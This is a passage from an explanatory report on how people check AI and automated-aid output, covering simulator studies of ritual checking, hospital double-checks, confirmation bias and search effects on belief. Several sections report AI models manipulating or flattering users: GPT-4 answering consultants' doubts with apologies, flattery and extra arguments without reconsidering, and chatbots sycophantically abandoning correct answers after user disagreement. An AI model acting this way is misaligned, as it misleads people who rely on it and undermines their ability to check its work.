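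The hardest condition to meet is that the intervention affects the decision only through checking. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, when people saw the AI's estimates, they spent 3.7 seconds less per statement but were right about 3.5 points more often. They did better because the estimates gave them information about the answer, so dividing the accuracy gain by the time saved would wrongly suggest that each extra second of checking lowers accuracy by nearly a point. Agarwal and colleagues instead estimated the effect of the reduced effort by assuming that their three measures of effort captured every way in which seeing the estimates changed what people learned for themselves. That assumption would fail if people read the same page less critically after seeing a confident estimate.

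The other experiments would run into similar trouble if a researcher used them this way.

| What the researchers changed | Another way it could affect the decision |
|---|---|
| Making people answer before seeing the advice | People may defend an answer they have already given |
| Highlighting the AI's route through a maze | The route itself reveals the error |
| Adding countdown clocks | People have less time to understand the puzzle and may feel stressed |
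| Raising the bonus | People may work harder on their own answer without checking the AI's |

A button that opens a source is a better instrument, but it may also make people suspicious of the AI or reassure them that someone has already checked the answer. The researcher can test for this by giving a third group a button that opens a page on the same topic that can't settle the question. If this group's decisions change as much as those of the group with the useful page, the button is affecting people in some way other than through the evidence. Comparing the two groups also separates the effect of useful evidence from the effect of opening a page.

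The researcher could instead block searching on randomly chosen questions. This would change checking more sharply than a button does, but people who can't search may become warier of the AI. Asking them how likely the AI is to be right would reveal some of this wariness. Swaroop's first experiment is a reason to keep each person's conditions the same throughout, because habits learned under one set of conditions can carry over to the next.

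Researchers should calculate the effect separately for right and wrong advice, because a button that only makes people suspicious would improve their answers when the AI is wrong and worsen them when it is right.

Measuring the effect of a small change in checking takes many decisions. If checking a decision raises its accuracy by ten percentage points, as in the worked example, and a warning leads people to check 15 percentage points more of their decisions, overall accuracy rises by only 1.5 points. Detecting that reliably takes nearly 15,000 decisions in each group, even if all the decisions are independent. Agarwal and colleagues collected 16,000 decisions under each condition and could detect a difference of about 1.4 points.

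An experiment with a decisive source can be much smaller. If a check adds 40 points to accuracy and the button raises the share of decisions that people check by 30 points, overall accuracy rises by 12 points. About 230 decisions in each group would be enough to detect that, though the experiment would need more if each person made several decisions. It would show whether checking can work when a good source is one click away, but not how much people gain from checking on the open web.

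## Complete checks that miss the error

A decisive source helps only if people take in what they open. They may instead fall into ritual checking, going through the steps without enough attention to notice an error. The clearest evidence for this comes from the simulated spacecraft mentioned earlier, where people checked an automated aid's diagnoses by clicking to open gauge readings.

### The nineteenth diagnosis

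In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 engineering students looked after the spacecraft's life-support system, which ran automatically until a fault occurred, such as a valve leaking or sticking open. An alarm then came on, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. The alarm stayed on after a wrong order, so students soon learned of a mistake. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appeared about twice a minute, so checking competed with other work.

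Everyone first trained for several hours and passed a test on diagnosing faults. Fourteen students then worked through five 40-minute blocks without help. The other 42 had an automated aid for three of the five blocks that named the cause of each fault. The researchers told them the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, six in each block, and then got the next one wrong. Of the 42 students, 18 ordered the wrong repair. The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 students without the aid diagnosed it correctly.

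Of the 18 students who made the mistake, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, and seven had skipped at least one. The share of necessary readings that students opened therefore didn't distinguish those who caught the error from those who missed it. Students had opened about 93% of the necessary readings while the aid was working properly, which left little room for the two groups to differ.

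On the faulty diagnosis, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while students who missed it took about as long as usual. The first group probably slowed down because they noticed the conflict, so this doesn't show that reading more slowly would have helped the others. On the 18 correct diagnoses, the two groups had spent equally long on each reading, so a supervisor could not have predicted from those cases who would miss the error.

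Manzey and colleagues concluded that some students had looked at the readings without registering what they meant. They thought misunderstanding was unlikely, because the students were well trained and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. But a record of clicks can't show what someone noticed, so some of the 11 students might have seen the conflict and trusted the aid anyway.

### Three kinds of failed check

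The second experiment was designed to settle this. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) first reported it in *Misuse of automation*, and the 2012 paper reports it again with the same 88 students, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. They then asked which diagnosis the aid had given, which readings the student had opened and how the critical readings related to each other.

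Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and the click log and the answers together sort them into three groups.

| Kind of failure | Opened every necessary reading? | Could report what the readings showed? | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check | No | (not part of the test) | 6 |
| Inattentive check | Yes | No | 4 |
| Evidence discounted | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Three of the four inattentive students said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. It had been much lower than normal. The fourth couldn't recall how two readings compared, although he had opened both, according to the log. Forgetting was not typical of the task, because only four of the 77 students who caught the error failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

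This is good evidence that those four students hadn't properly taken in the readings, but it doesn't show why. They may have barely looked, or looked and seen what they expected, or forgotten the reading within moments and worked out their answer from the diagnosis. In all these cases the student made a complete check and learned nothing from it.

The student who discounted the evidence could describe every contradictory reading but gave no clear reason for accepting the diagnosis. A rule about which source to believe might have helped him, but it would not help someone who hadn't noticed a disagreement. Making the missing readings easier to reach would help only the six who had skipped them.

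Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, warn against blaming all errors made with computer support on complacency, which implies that the operator is at fault. They had studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, and found that it led some readers to make more errors on some cases, even where readers said they mistrusted it. One possible reason is that false prompts take up time and attention, leaving less for the rest of the image. Another is that readers who notice a borderline feature wait to see whether the software marks it and dismiss it if it doesn't, so they can miss a cancer despite looking carefully.

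### When coverage does predict errors

In an earlier experiment with the same kind of simulator, students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had checked less beforehand. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, analysed 23 students, 74% of whom accepted the wrong diagnosis. The aid had diagnosed the first nine faults correctly. On those faults, the students who later accepted the wrong diagnosis opened 49% of the relevant readings, while those who later caught the error opened 89%. Even so, about a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to reject it.

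The two results are compatible. Bahner and colleagues counted all the readings that were useful for a check, whereas the 2012 paper's comparison counted only the essential ones, so the percentages don't measure the same thing. The difference in how much people's checking varied probably matters more. Students in the 2008 experiment opened only 60% of the relevant readings on average, and some checked far more than others. In the 2012 paper, nearly everyone opened nearly all the essential readings. Coverage can predict errors when some people skip steps, but it varies too little to predict much when almost everyone completes them.

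If an employer requires staff to open certain sources and everyone does, the record of who opened them no longer helps to identify who would catch an error.

### How reliable systems wear checks down

Reichenbach and colleagues describe two feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis raises a person's trust in the aid, so they put less effort into checking it. Because the aid is usually right, this usually does no harm, and they reduce their effort further. A failure has a much stronger effect in the opposite direction.

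During this process, people can keep doing the steps of a check after their attention has slipped. Skipping a step visibly breaks the instructions, and clicking on a gauge is quick and soon becomes routine, but paying attention is tiring and nobody can see when it lapses. People who want to save effort without breaking a rule will therefore tend to let their attention go first. This plausibly explains the four inattentive students, but the experiments didn't track attention from one fault to the next, so they can't confirm the order of events.

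The evidence that checking declines gradually is mixed. Over the three aided blocks in the first experiment, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, and kept opening the essential ones. That could be early neglect or a sensible way to save effort. In the second experiment, half the students saw five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and half saw 20. If a reliable aid steadily reduced checking, the longer run should have produced more errors, but it produced five and the shorter run produced six. Manzey and colleagues caution that such effects develop over months and years in real workplaces, while a laboratory study has only a few hours to reproduce them.

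A single failure had a clearer effect. Half of the 88 students were given a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of those 44 accepted the final wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail (20.4%). Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Checking did not decline as trust recovered. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings when the diagnosis was correct, compared with 92% for the others.

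The lesson may be narrow, however. Bahner and colleagues let half their students discover during training that the aid sometimes failed to raise an alarm. Those students then watched the system more closely, and only 18% of them overlooked the next missing alarm, compared with 80% of the students who had just been told that failures could happen. But they accepted the wrong diagnosis as often as the others. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a reference may similarly become more careful about references but not about figures.

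Warnings alone seem to do little. The students in these experiments knew that the aid could fail and had instructions to check it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent people, including experts, from following wrong advice. They explained this mainly in terms of attention, and found that people neglect to monitor automation when other tasks compete for their attention.

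### Whether compulsory checking teaches people to stop checking

Rowe (2026), in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, applies a similar argument to education. Universities tell students to verify all chatbot output, partly in the hope that they will find mistakes and become sceptical. Rowe argues that this worked when mistakes were frequent and crude, but that as models improve, the remaining errors are plausible ones that students can't catch. Students check, find nothing, and conclude that the tool is reliable. Rowe calls this an "extinction schedule", after the way a learned behaviour fades when it stops being rewarded.

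As models improve, people may catch far fewer errors per hour of checking. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool makes one error in 50 outputs, a check takes a minute, and people who check every output catch half the errors. They catch one error per 100 minutes of checking. If a better model makes one error in 500 outputs, and people catch only a fifth of those because they are harder to spot, they catch one per 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours.

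Rowe offers an argument but no data, and the simulator results support only part of it. Students' trust rose as they saw more correct diagnoses. But one early failure led students to keep opening the readings for the rest of a two-hour session, so checking may need less reward than Rowe supposes. However, the simulator alerted students when they had ordered the wrong repair, whereas a student who misses a chatbot's error in an essay may never find out.

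Testing the claim would require three randomly assigned groups. The first would spend some weeks checking output that contained few errors, which they could rarely find. The second would do the same exercise with errors they could find, and would learn afterwards which ones they had missed. The third would do no exercise. Some weeks later, all three groups would use a chatbot for an ordinary assignment, with no instruction to check its answers, and the researcher would make a randomly chosen subset of those answers wrong.

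If Rowe is right, the students given hard-to-find errors will check less than those who did no exercise, or will give no extra attention to the wrong answers. Finding only that they check less than the students who got feedback would show that feedback helps, but not that the compulsory exercise does harm.

### Second checks in hospitals

Hospitals have used compulsory checks for decades. For many medicines, a second nurse has to verify the dose before the first one gives it. Policies often ask for an independent double-check, in which each nurse goes through every step separately, without hearing the other's answer.

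*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study in which Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to children in one hospital. The hospital's policy required an independent double-check for nearly 70% of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for 1% of those doses and shared information as they checked for 93%. The remaining 6% or so got an incomplete check or none. Doses that got the required second check had errors about as often as doses that didn't, and the errors were no less serious.

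Compliance was so high that few doses went unchecked, so the comparison can't rule out a modest benefit. Nurses may also have skipped the check when they judged a dose to be safe. When the policy let nurses choose whether to double-check a medicine, however, the study found fewer errors in the doses they checked, at 29 per 100 doses compared with 37. People may pay more attention to a check they choose to make than to one they have to make, but those doses could also have differed in other ways.

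In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers often measure adherence by whether someone documented a second check, which reveals little about whether the check was independent or attentive. They also cite evidence that nurses may come to do the task automatically, and that each of the two checkers may leave responsibility to the other.

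Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All required double-checks for at least some medicines, and 63% said that the checks must be independent, but only 26% explained how to do an independent check or why independence matters. A medication safety officer who answered their survey said that "the action takes place but the method is not safe", and contrasted asking a colleague "can you check this morphine?", which supplies the answer, with asking "what is this?"

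Nurses who share the answer may miss errors because they expect to agree, because they have stopped paying attention, or both. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that removed the expectation of agreement by making the checks independent. In simulations, 82 nurses had to give medicines into which the researchers had put errors. Nurses caught 66% of the errors when one of them checked and 78% with an independent double-check, which took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

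All of the gain came from experienced nurses, who caught 63% of errors alone and 83% with a double-check. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73% alone and 67% with a double-check, a difference that could be due to chance. They also caught more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The researchers call this social loafing, a tendency to make less effort on a shared task.

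Two checkers who each catch 66% of errors, and whose misses are unrelated, should together catch about 89%. The pairs caught 78%. Social loafing could explain part of the shortfall, and so could errors that every nurse finds hard to spot. An organisation that has two people approve an AI's output shouldn't assume that the second reviewer halves the number of errors that get through.

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double-checking prevents more errors than single-checking. Only three studies were of good quality, and only one of those found a significant reduction in errors. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* replies that all seven reviewed studies that tested for a link found fewer errors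 with double-checking, although it concedes that some had weak methods.

Westbrook wants hospitals to let nurses decide when a second check is worthwhile, and cites a 2024 study by Konwinski and colleagues. In that study, a US children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines, and over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year English research programme that includes a trial of safe single-checking. The evidence so far suggests that an independent check by an experienced nurse can catch more errors, but that the shared check nurses usually perform adds little.

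### What ritual checking looks like in a log

Suppose four people review an AI's summaries of documents. Each opens the source document for every summary, and the last summary contradicts its source.

| Reviewer | Seconds per source, correct summaries | Seconds on the source, wrong summary | Decision on the wrong summary | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | Approves | Ritual check |
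| B | 8 | 25 | Rejects | Noticed the conflict and looked again |
| C | 8 | 25 | Approves | Noticed something but discounted or misread it |
| D | 8 | 8 | Rejects | Saw the error at a glance |

Coverage is 100% for all four reviewers. A completed every step, spent no extra time on the wrong output, and made the wrong decision, which suggests a ritual check. Time alone would not distinguish A from D, and the decision alone would not distinguish A from C. The pattern is only suggestive, because A may have read the source properly but lacked the knowledge to see the conflict. Asking each reviewer immediately afterwards what was in the source would help separate these cases.

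On the correct summaries, the four reviewers look the same. If a tool is right 98% of the time, 98% of the log consists of cases like these. Studying more of them won't help an employer find ritual checking, so the employer needs cases where the AI is known to be wrong, which usually means planting errors. An employer can still spot a check too short to have been real, such as three seconds on a page of dense figures.

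### What a single failure and a small group can show

The simulator experiments show that a complete check can miss an unambiguous error, because trained people missed one after a complete check, with all their clicks recorded. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Among people who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 61% had opened everything they needed in the first experiment of the 2012 paper, 45% in the second and about 20% in the 2008 study. The 61% comes from only 18 people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 80%. Four of 11 people checked completely but without awareness, with an interval from 15% to 65%.

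The benefit of having seen an earlier failure is also less certain than the drop from 20.4% to 4.5% suggests. Reichenbach and colleagues report a significant difference (p < .03), but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives p = .049. It would have given p = .12 if one more of the students who had seen a failure had accepted the wrong diagnosis. The finding fits the general pattern that failures reduce trust, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

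Most students saw only one wrong diagnosis during the experiment, so the experiments can't show whether a student who missed it was habitually inattentive or lapsed for a few seconds. They also can't show how much the results depended on that particular fault, because everyone in the first experiment saw the same wrong diagnosis.

Estimating the share of accepted errors that follow a complete check, to within ten percentage points either way, takes about 96 accepted errors. If one person in five accepts a wrong output, a study needs about 480 participants who each see one. Showing each person several wrong outputs would reduce the number of participants needed, but anyone who notices the first is likely to check the rest differently, as the students who saw an early failure did. A researcher who wants to study checks under a reliable AI should therefore recruit more people, show each of them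 one error late in the session, and vary which error they see.

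## Checks that look only for agreement

A person can read every page attentively and still miss an error if the pages would have supported the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Someone who gets the answer "Venezuela" and searches for "Venezuela plant biodiversity" will find pages about the country's many plant species, although the right answer is Colombia. This search is a confirmatory check, which looks for support for the AI's answer and would probably find some even if the answer were wrong. A falsifying check, such as searching for "South American countries by number of plant species", would probably come out differently if the answer were wrong. The distinction goes back to an experiment on how people test their guesses.

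### The 2-4-6 experiment

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover it, they wrote down other sets of three numbers and their reason for choosing each set, and he told them whether each one fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

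Six students gave the right rule the first time they announced one, and 22 gave a wrong one, usually something narrower such as "increasing intervals of two". In two of the records that Wason printed, the students began by trying 8-10-12, 14-16-18 and 20-22-24, then three consecutive odd numbers, and learned each time that the numbers fitted. One then announced that the rule was to add two each time. The other tried 1-2-3, which doesn't go up in twos, learned that it fitted as well, and went on to find the rule.

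For every test that fitted the reasons they had given, the six successful students made an average of 1.79 that didn't, compared with 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. The successful students also made more tests, 8.0 on average compared with 3.7, so effort was associated with success in this experiment. But more tests of the same kind would not have helped, because someone who believes that the numbers go up in twos could try a thousand such sets and every one would fit.

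### When looking for agreement is sensible

Psychologists came to treat this habit as a general flaw in reasoning. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) replied that testing cases where you expect a "yes" is often the best way to find out that you are wrong.

Suppose a hospital stocks 1,000 medicines, and a chatbot lists 100 of them as recalled. In fact 100 have been, but only 60 of those are on the list. A pharmacist who looks up a medicine on the list has a 40% chance of finding a mistake, while one who looks up a medicine that isn't on it has a 4% chance (40 in 900). Klayman and Ha show that when a guess picks out about as many cases as really have the property, the two chances are related as follows, where p is the share of all cases that have the property:

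Chance of a mistake among cases the guess includes ÷ chance among cases it leaves out ≈ (1 − p) ÷ p

Here p is 0.1, so looking up a listed medicine is nine times as likely to expose a mistake as looking up an unlisted one. Looking where you expect a "yes" is the better test whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property. But it finds only one kind of mistake, and misses the 40 recalled medicines that aren't on the list. Those could harm patients, and the pharmacist can find them only by looking up unlisted medicines.

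The strategy fails when the guess is narrower than the truth, as it was for most of Wason's students. If a chatbot states that a drug causes drowsiness in people over 65, but the drug does so in adults of every age, every study of older patients will be consistent with the claim.

Checking only for agreement also fails when the evidence would look the same whether or not the answer is right. Klayman and Ha discuss experiments in which people had to find out whether someone was an extrovert and often chose to ask what the person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts give similar answers to that question. Klayman and Ha blame the choice of question rather than the habit of looking for a "yes". Searching for "Venezuela plant biodiversity" has the same problem, because the pages it turns up would exist whichever country came second.

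### What a check can add to belief

Bayes' rule gives the value of a check from three numbers: how likely the AI was to be right beforehand, how often the check agrees with it when it is right, and how often the check agrees when it is wrong. The figures here are invented. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and searching for its answer finds support 95% of the time if the answer is right and 85% if it is wrong. After the search finds support, the probability that the AI is right is:

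(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.76 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 82%

The search has added two percentage points. If it finds no support, the probability falls to 57%, so the AI is still more likely to be right than wrong. Someone who only has to accept or reject the answer would make the same decision without searching.

Suppose the person instead searches for the question without the AI's answer, and what they find matches that answer 90% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. A match raises the probability that the answer is right to 95%, and a mismatch lowers it to 33%. Out of 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong, this search conflicts with 16 of the wrong ones. Searching for the AI's answer fails to find support for only three of them.

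The two searches take about the same time, so they would look the same in a log of minutes or pages. Extra effort doesn't make up for the difference. Five confirmatory searches that all find support would raise the probability to 87%, even if they were independent of one another, which is lower than the probability after one match from searching the question alone.

A mismatch isn't always a reason to reject the AI's answer. In this example, searching the question also produces a mismatch for eight of the 80 right answers. If the AI were right 98% of the time, its answer would still have an 86% chance of being right after a mismatch, so the person should look further before overruling it.

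The same calculation applies to other common ways of checking. The two rows about pages assume that each page independently agrees with the AI 60% of the time if the AI is right and 40% of the time if the AI is wrong.

| Check | Agrees if the AI is right | Agrees if the AI is wrong | Chance the AI is right after agreement | Chance after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the AI's answer | 95% | 85% | 82% | 57% |
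| Search for the question alone | 90% | 20% | 95% | 33% |
| Open up to five pages, stopping at one that agrees | 99% | 92% | 81% | 35% |
| Read five pages and go with the majority | 68% | 32% | 90% | 65% |
| Ask the same chatbot if it is sure | 90% | 75% | 83% | 62% |
| Ask a second AI, telling it the answer | 95% | 60% | 86% | 33% |
| Ask a second AI only the question | 85% | 15% | 96% | 41% |

### Searching for the answer and stopping when a page agrees

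People often take their search terms from the claim they are checking. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 765 searches by people judging misleading news articles. The searches came from a study by Aslett and colleagues, which found that searching can raise belief in false claims. People who came to believe an article used more words from its headline in their searches. Aslett and colleagues suggested that unusual terms in a dubious article appear mainly on other dubious pages, so searching for those terms brings up pages that agree with the article.

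People who already believed an article may also have been more likely to copy its wording, so the correlation doesn't show that copying misled them. Elsweiler and colleagues add that copying words from a trustworthy article might be harmless. A chatbot's answer can mislead in a more ordinary way than a fake headline, since many respectable pages discuss Venezuela's plants.

Stopping at the first page that agrees is a separate problem. In the table, a person willing to open up to five pages will find one that supports a wrong answer 92% of the time. Finding such a page is therefore almost no evidence that the AI is right, and it is weaker evidence the more pages the person is willing to open. Someone who reads all five pages and counts how many agree learns much more, as long as the pages aren't copies of each other.

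Elsweiler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which searchers favoured results that confirmed what they already believed. Research on automated warnings suggests that people also demand more evidence before going against a system than before going along with it. In *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems* (Günzler and Manzey, 2013), people did a monitoring task with an "assistant system" whose cues were correct 90% of the time for one group and 10% for the other. Both groups faced the same uncertainty, because doing the opposite of a cue that is wrong 90% of the time is right 90% of the time. Yet people put a lot of effort into checking the raw data when the cues were usually wrong, and little when they were usually right.

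If chatbot users behave like this, they will quickly accept a page that agrees with the AI and keep looking when a page disagrees. Their extra checking would protect them much more from rejecting correct answers than from accepting wrong ones.

### Asking the same chatbot again

Asking a chatbot if it is sure helps only if the chatbot then changes wrong answers more often than right ones. There is evidence that chatbots defend doubtful answers and abandon good ones.

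Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes "GenAI as a Power Persuader", a paper by researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick. It followed 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics in its favour. If they persisted, it produced apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency without changing the recommendation, and then a wider range of arguments. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study had 244 consultants, so the 72 are probably those who tried to validate the output.

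The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, it is hard to know when GPT-4 should have changed its answer. The study is better evidence that a model can respond to doubt by trying to persuade the user than that questioning a model leads to worse decisions.

Other models agree with users too easily. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites work by Fanous and colleagues in which models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after a user disagreed. In a study by Wang and colleagues, user statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. If a person asks "isn't it Colombia?", a yes may show only that the chatbot tends to agree with people.

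Batista and Griffiths tested this problem with a version of Wason's task. The 557 participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and got another set of numbers from a chatbot running GPT-5.1, for three rounds. The rule this time was that all three numbers were even. With the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, 5.9% of people found it. When the numbers came from a fixed list, regardless of the person's guess, 29.5% did. When the chatbot was instructed to supply numbers that fitted the guess, 8.4% did, about as few as with the ordinary chatbot.

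They explain this with a model of a perfectly rational person who doesn't realise that the chatbot is choosing examples to fit. The person offers a guess, h, with a probability equal to their belief in it after seeing the first evidence, d₀. The chatbot then supplies an example, d₁, of the kind that h predicts. Averaged over all the guesses the person might have offered, these examples are exactly what the person already expected, so they don't change the average belief in any rule:

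Average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Each person still becomes more confident in whichever guess they offered. The same would happen to someone who tells a chatbot their theory and asks for examples.

Asking again can still be worthwhile when the reply brings in something new, such as a link the person can open.

### Asking a second AI

A second AI can give an independent opinion, but it may not if it is told the first AI's answer. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave AI agents questions about fictional people and events, with a small set of documents to search. On some runs, the user's message suggested a wrong answer. The agents could search or open documents up to eight times before answering.

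The wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four other models lost between 15 and 34 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no accuracy. Xiao and Yu excluded a tenth model because too many of its responses were missing.

The models went wrong in different ways. When given the wrong suggestion, the two GPT-5.6 models were less likely to retrieve any document that supported the right answer (by 55.5 and 41 points). GLM-5 retrieved such documents as often as before, but its accuracy still fell by 21 points. A user who sees that the second AI searched for evidence can't tell whether it looked for the right evidence or used it.

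In a separate test, Xiao and Yu showed agents the same search results with the page for either the right or the wrong answer on top. Nine of the ten models chose the wrong answer more often when its page came first, by between 8 and 66 points.

These experiments used documents of about 18 words, and the suggestion came from a user, not another AI, so the losses may differ in ordinary use. Still, asking the second AI only the question and then comparing the answers takes no extra effort. Walsh reports that the researchers who studied the consultants recommend "judge agents", AI systems that criticise another system's output. A judge has to see the output to criticise it, but it can answer the question first.

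Two AIs trained on the same sources may also make the same mistake, even if neither sees the other's answer. If the second AI in the table repeated the first one's wrong answers 50% of the time instead of 15%, agreement would raise the chance that the first was right to only 87%.

### Remedies and where researchers have tried them

One remedy is to answer the question before looking at the AI's answer. Experiments on this, including some with meals, puzzles and nurses' double-checks, had mixed results. Most involved people weighing advice, not searching for evidence. Answering first helps less when the person makes the same mistake as the AI, since they then have two reasons to look for agreement.

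Another way to avoid a one-sided check is to search for a rival answer. Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's task in which Tweney and colleagues labelled every set of numbers either "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying whether it fitted the rule. People looked for examples of both rules, and many more of them solved the task, even though they made fewer tests that they expected to fail. The benefit came from having two ideas to test. The person checking therefore has to compare the results of both searches, because searching only for "Colombia plant biodiversity" would be as one-sided as searching only for Venezuela.

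Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea on language models in *Failing to Falsify*. The models also mostly proposed tests that fitted their guesses. Among six models that reasoned at length before answering, the average success rate was 42%. It rose to 57% with the two-rule version and to 55% when the models were told to construct an example opposite to the previous one in some respect. Among five models that answered without such reasoning, the success rate was 19%. It fell to 13% with the two-rule version and rose to 25% with the instruction about opposites.

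Telling people to consider the opposite has worked less well when they search for information. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) studied people whose search terms reflected their existing beliefs and found that prompting them to correct for this had limited effect. According to Freeman Magazine, from Tulane University's business school, prompts to consider other perspectives or search more did little.

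Elsweiler and colleagues gave 200 people a misleading news article to check, with one of four search tips or none. No tip reliably improved the quality of people's search results. Of those who got no tip, 60% recognised the article as misleading, compared with 55% of those told to use their own words and 78% of those advised to read all the search results before writing a query. Each group had only about 40 people, so even the larger gap could be due to chance.

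Xiao and Yu got mixed results when they told AI agents that had received a wrong suggestion to seek evidence against it or to read both sides. In some cases the agents opened more of the evidence against the suggestion but became less accurate. In others they became more accurate with little change in what they opened. As with people, opening the right document didn't guarantee that an agent would use it.

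Changing what a search tool returns looks more promising than instructing its users. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine and a chatbot that gave broader results than people had asked for, and people became more willing to change their beliefs. Participants rated the broader results as just as useful and relevant as ordinary ones, Scientific American reports. These studies were about belief, and people who change their beliefs don't always end up with more accurate ones.

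A study of chatbot users can record how they check, as well as how much, by logging their search queries. A query that contains the AI's answer and no alternative is probably an attempt to confirm it. To test whether the kind of check matters, a researcher could have half the participants search before they see the AI's answer and half afterwards, with the same limits on time and pages. If it does, people who search first should reject more wrong answers with no more effort, and without rejecting many more right ones.

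## Checks that raise confidence without raising accuracy

Someone who searches for "Venezuela plant biodiversity" and reads about Venezuela's forests will probably keep the chatbot's wrong answer and feel more confident in it. The extra confidence matters because it affects what people do next. A person who might ask a botanist when 60% sure might put the answer in a report when 80% sure.

### Calibration and discrimination

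A person's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the answers they are 80% sure of are correct. It shows discrimination if it is higher when they are right than when they are wrong. A person can have one without the other. Someone who is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

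In this invented example, people answer 100 questions with an AI's help and rate their confidence before and after checking.

| | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 80% |
| Average confidence when right | 64% | 84% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 54% | 74% |

Checking has made these people overconfident by 20 percentage points and left discrimination at 10 points. If they act on any answer they are at least 70% sure of, and their ratings stay close to the averages, they would have acted on none of the 100 answers before checking and would act on all of them afterward, including the 40 wrong ones.

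### Searching online about false news

Research on news articles provides evidence that checking can increase belief in something false. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments run in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. Participants judged whether popular articles were true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. A panel of professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers took the panel's most common verdict as correct.

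In the first and last experiments, the researchers told some people to search online and compared them with others who were not told to. In the other three, people judged each article before and after searching. The third experiment reused the second's articles some months later, and the fourth used only articles about COVID-19. The table shows, in percentage points, how much searching changed the share of judgements that an article was true.

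| Experiment | Judgements of false articles | Change for false articles | Change for true articles | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers and non-searchers | 2,275 | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Before and after searching | 2,020 | +7.1 | +2.1 (not reliable) | −5.0 |
| 3. Before and after, months later | 1,964 | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. Before and after, COVID-19 | 772 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not reliable) | −3.7 |
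| 5. Searchers and non-searchers, results logged | 1,485 | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment, by about a fifth of the original rate in the first four. Searching also tended to raise belief in true articles, and the gap between belief in true and false articles grew slightly in two experiments and shrank in three. The last column subtracts one published estimate from another and has no margin of error, but it gives little sign that searching made people better at telling true articles from false ones.

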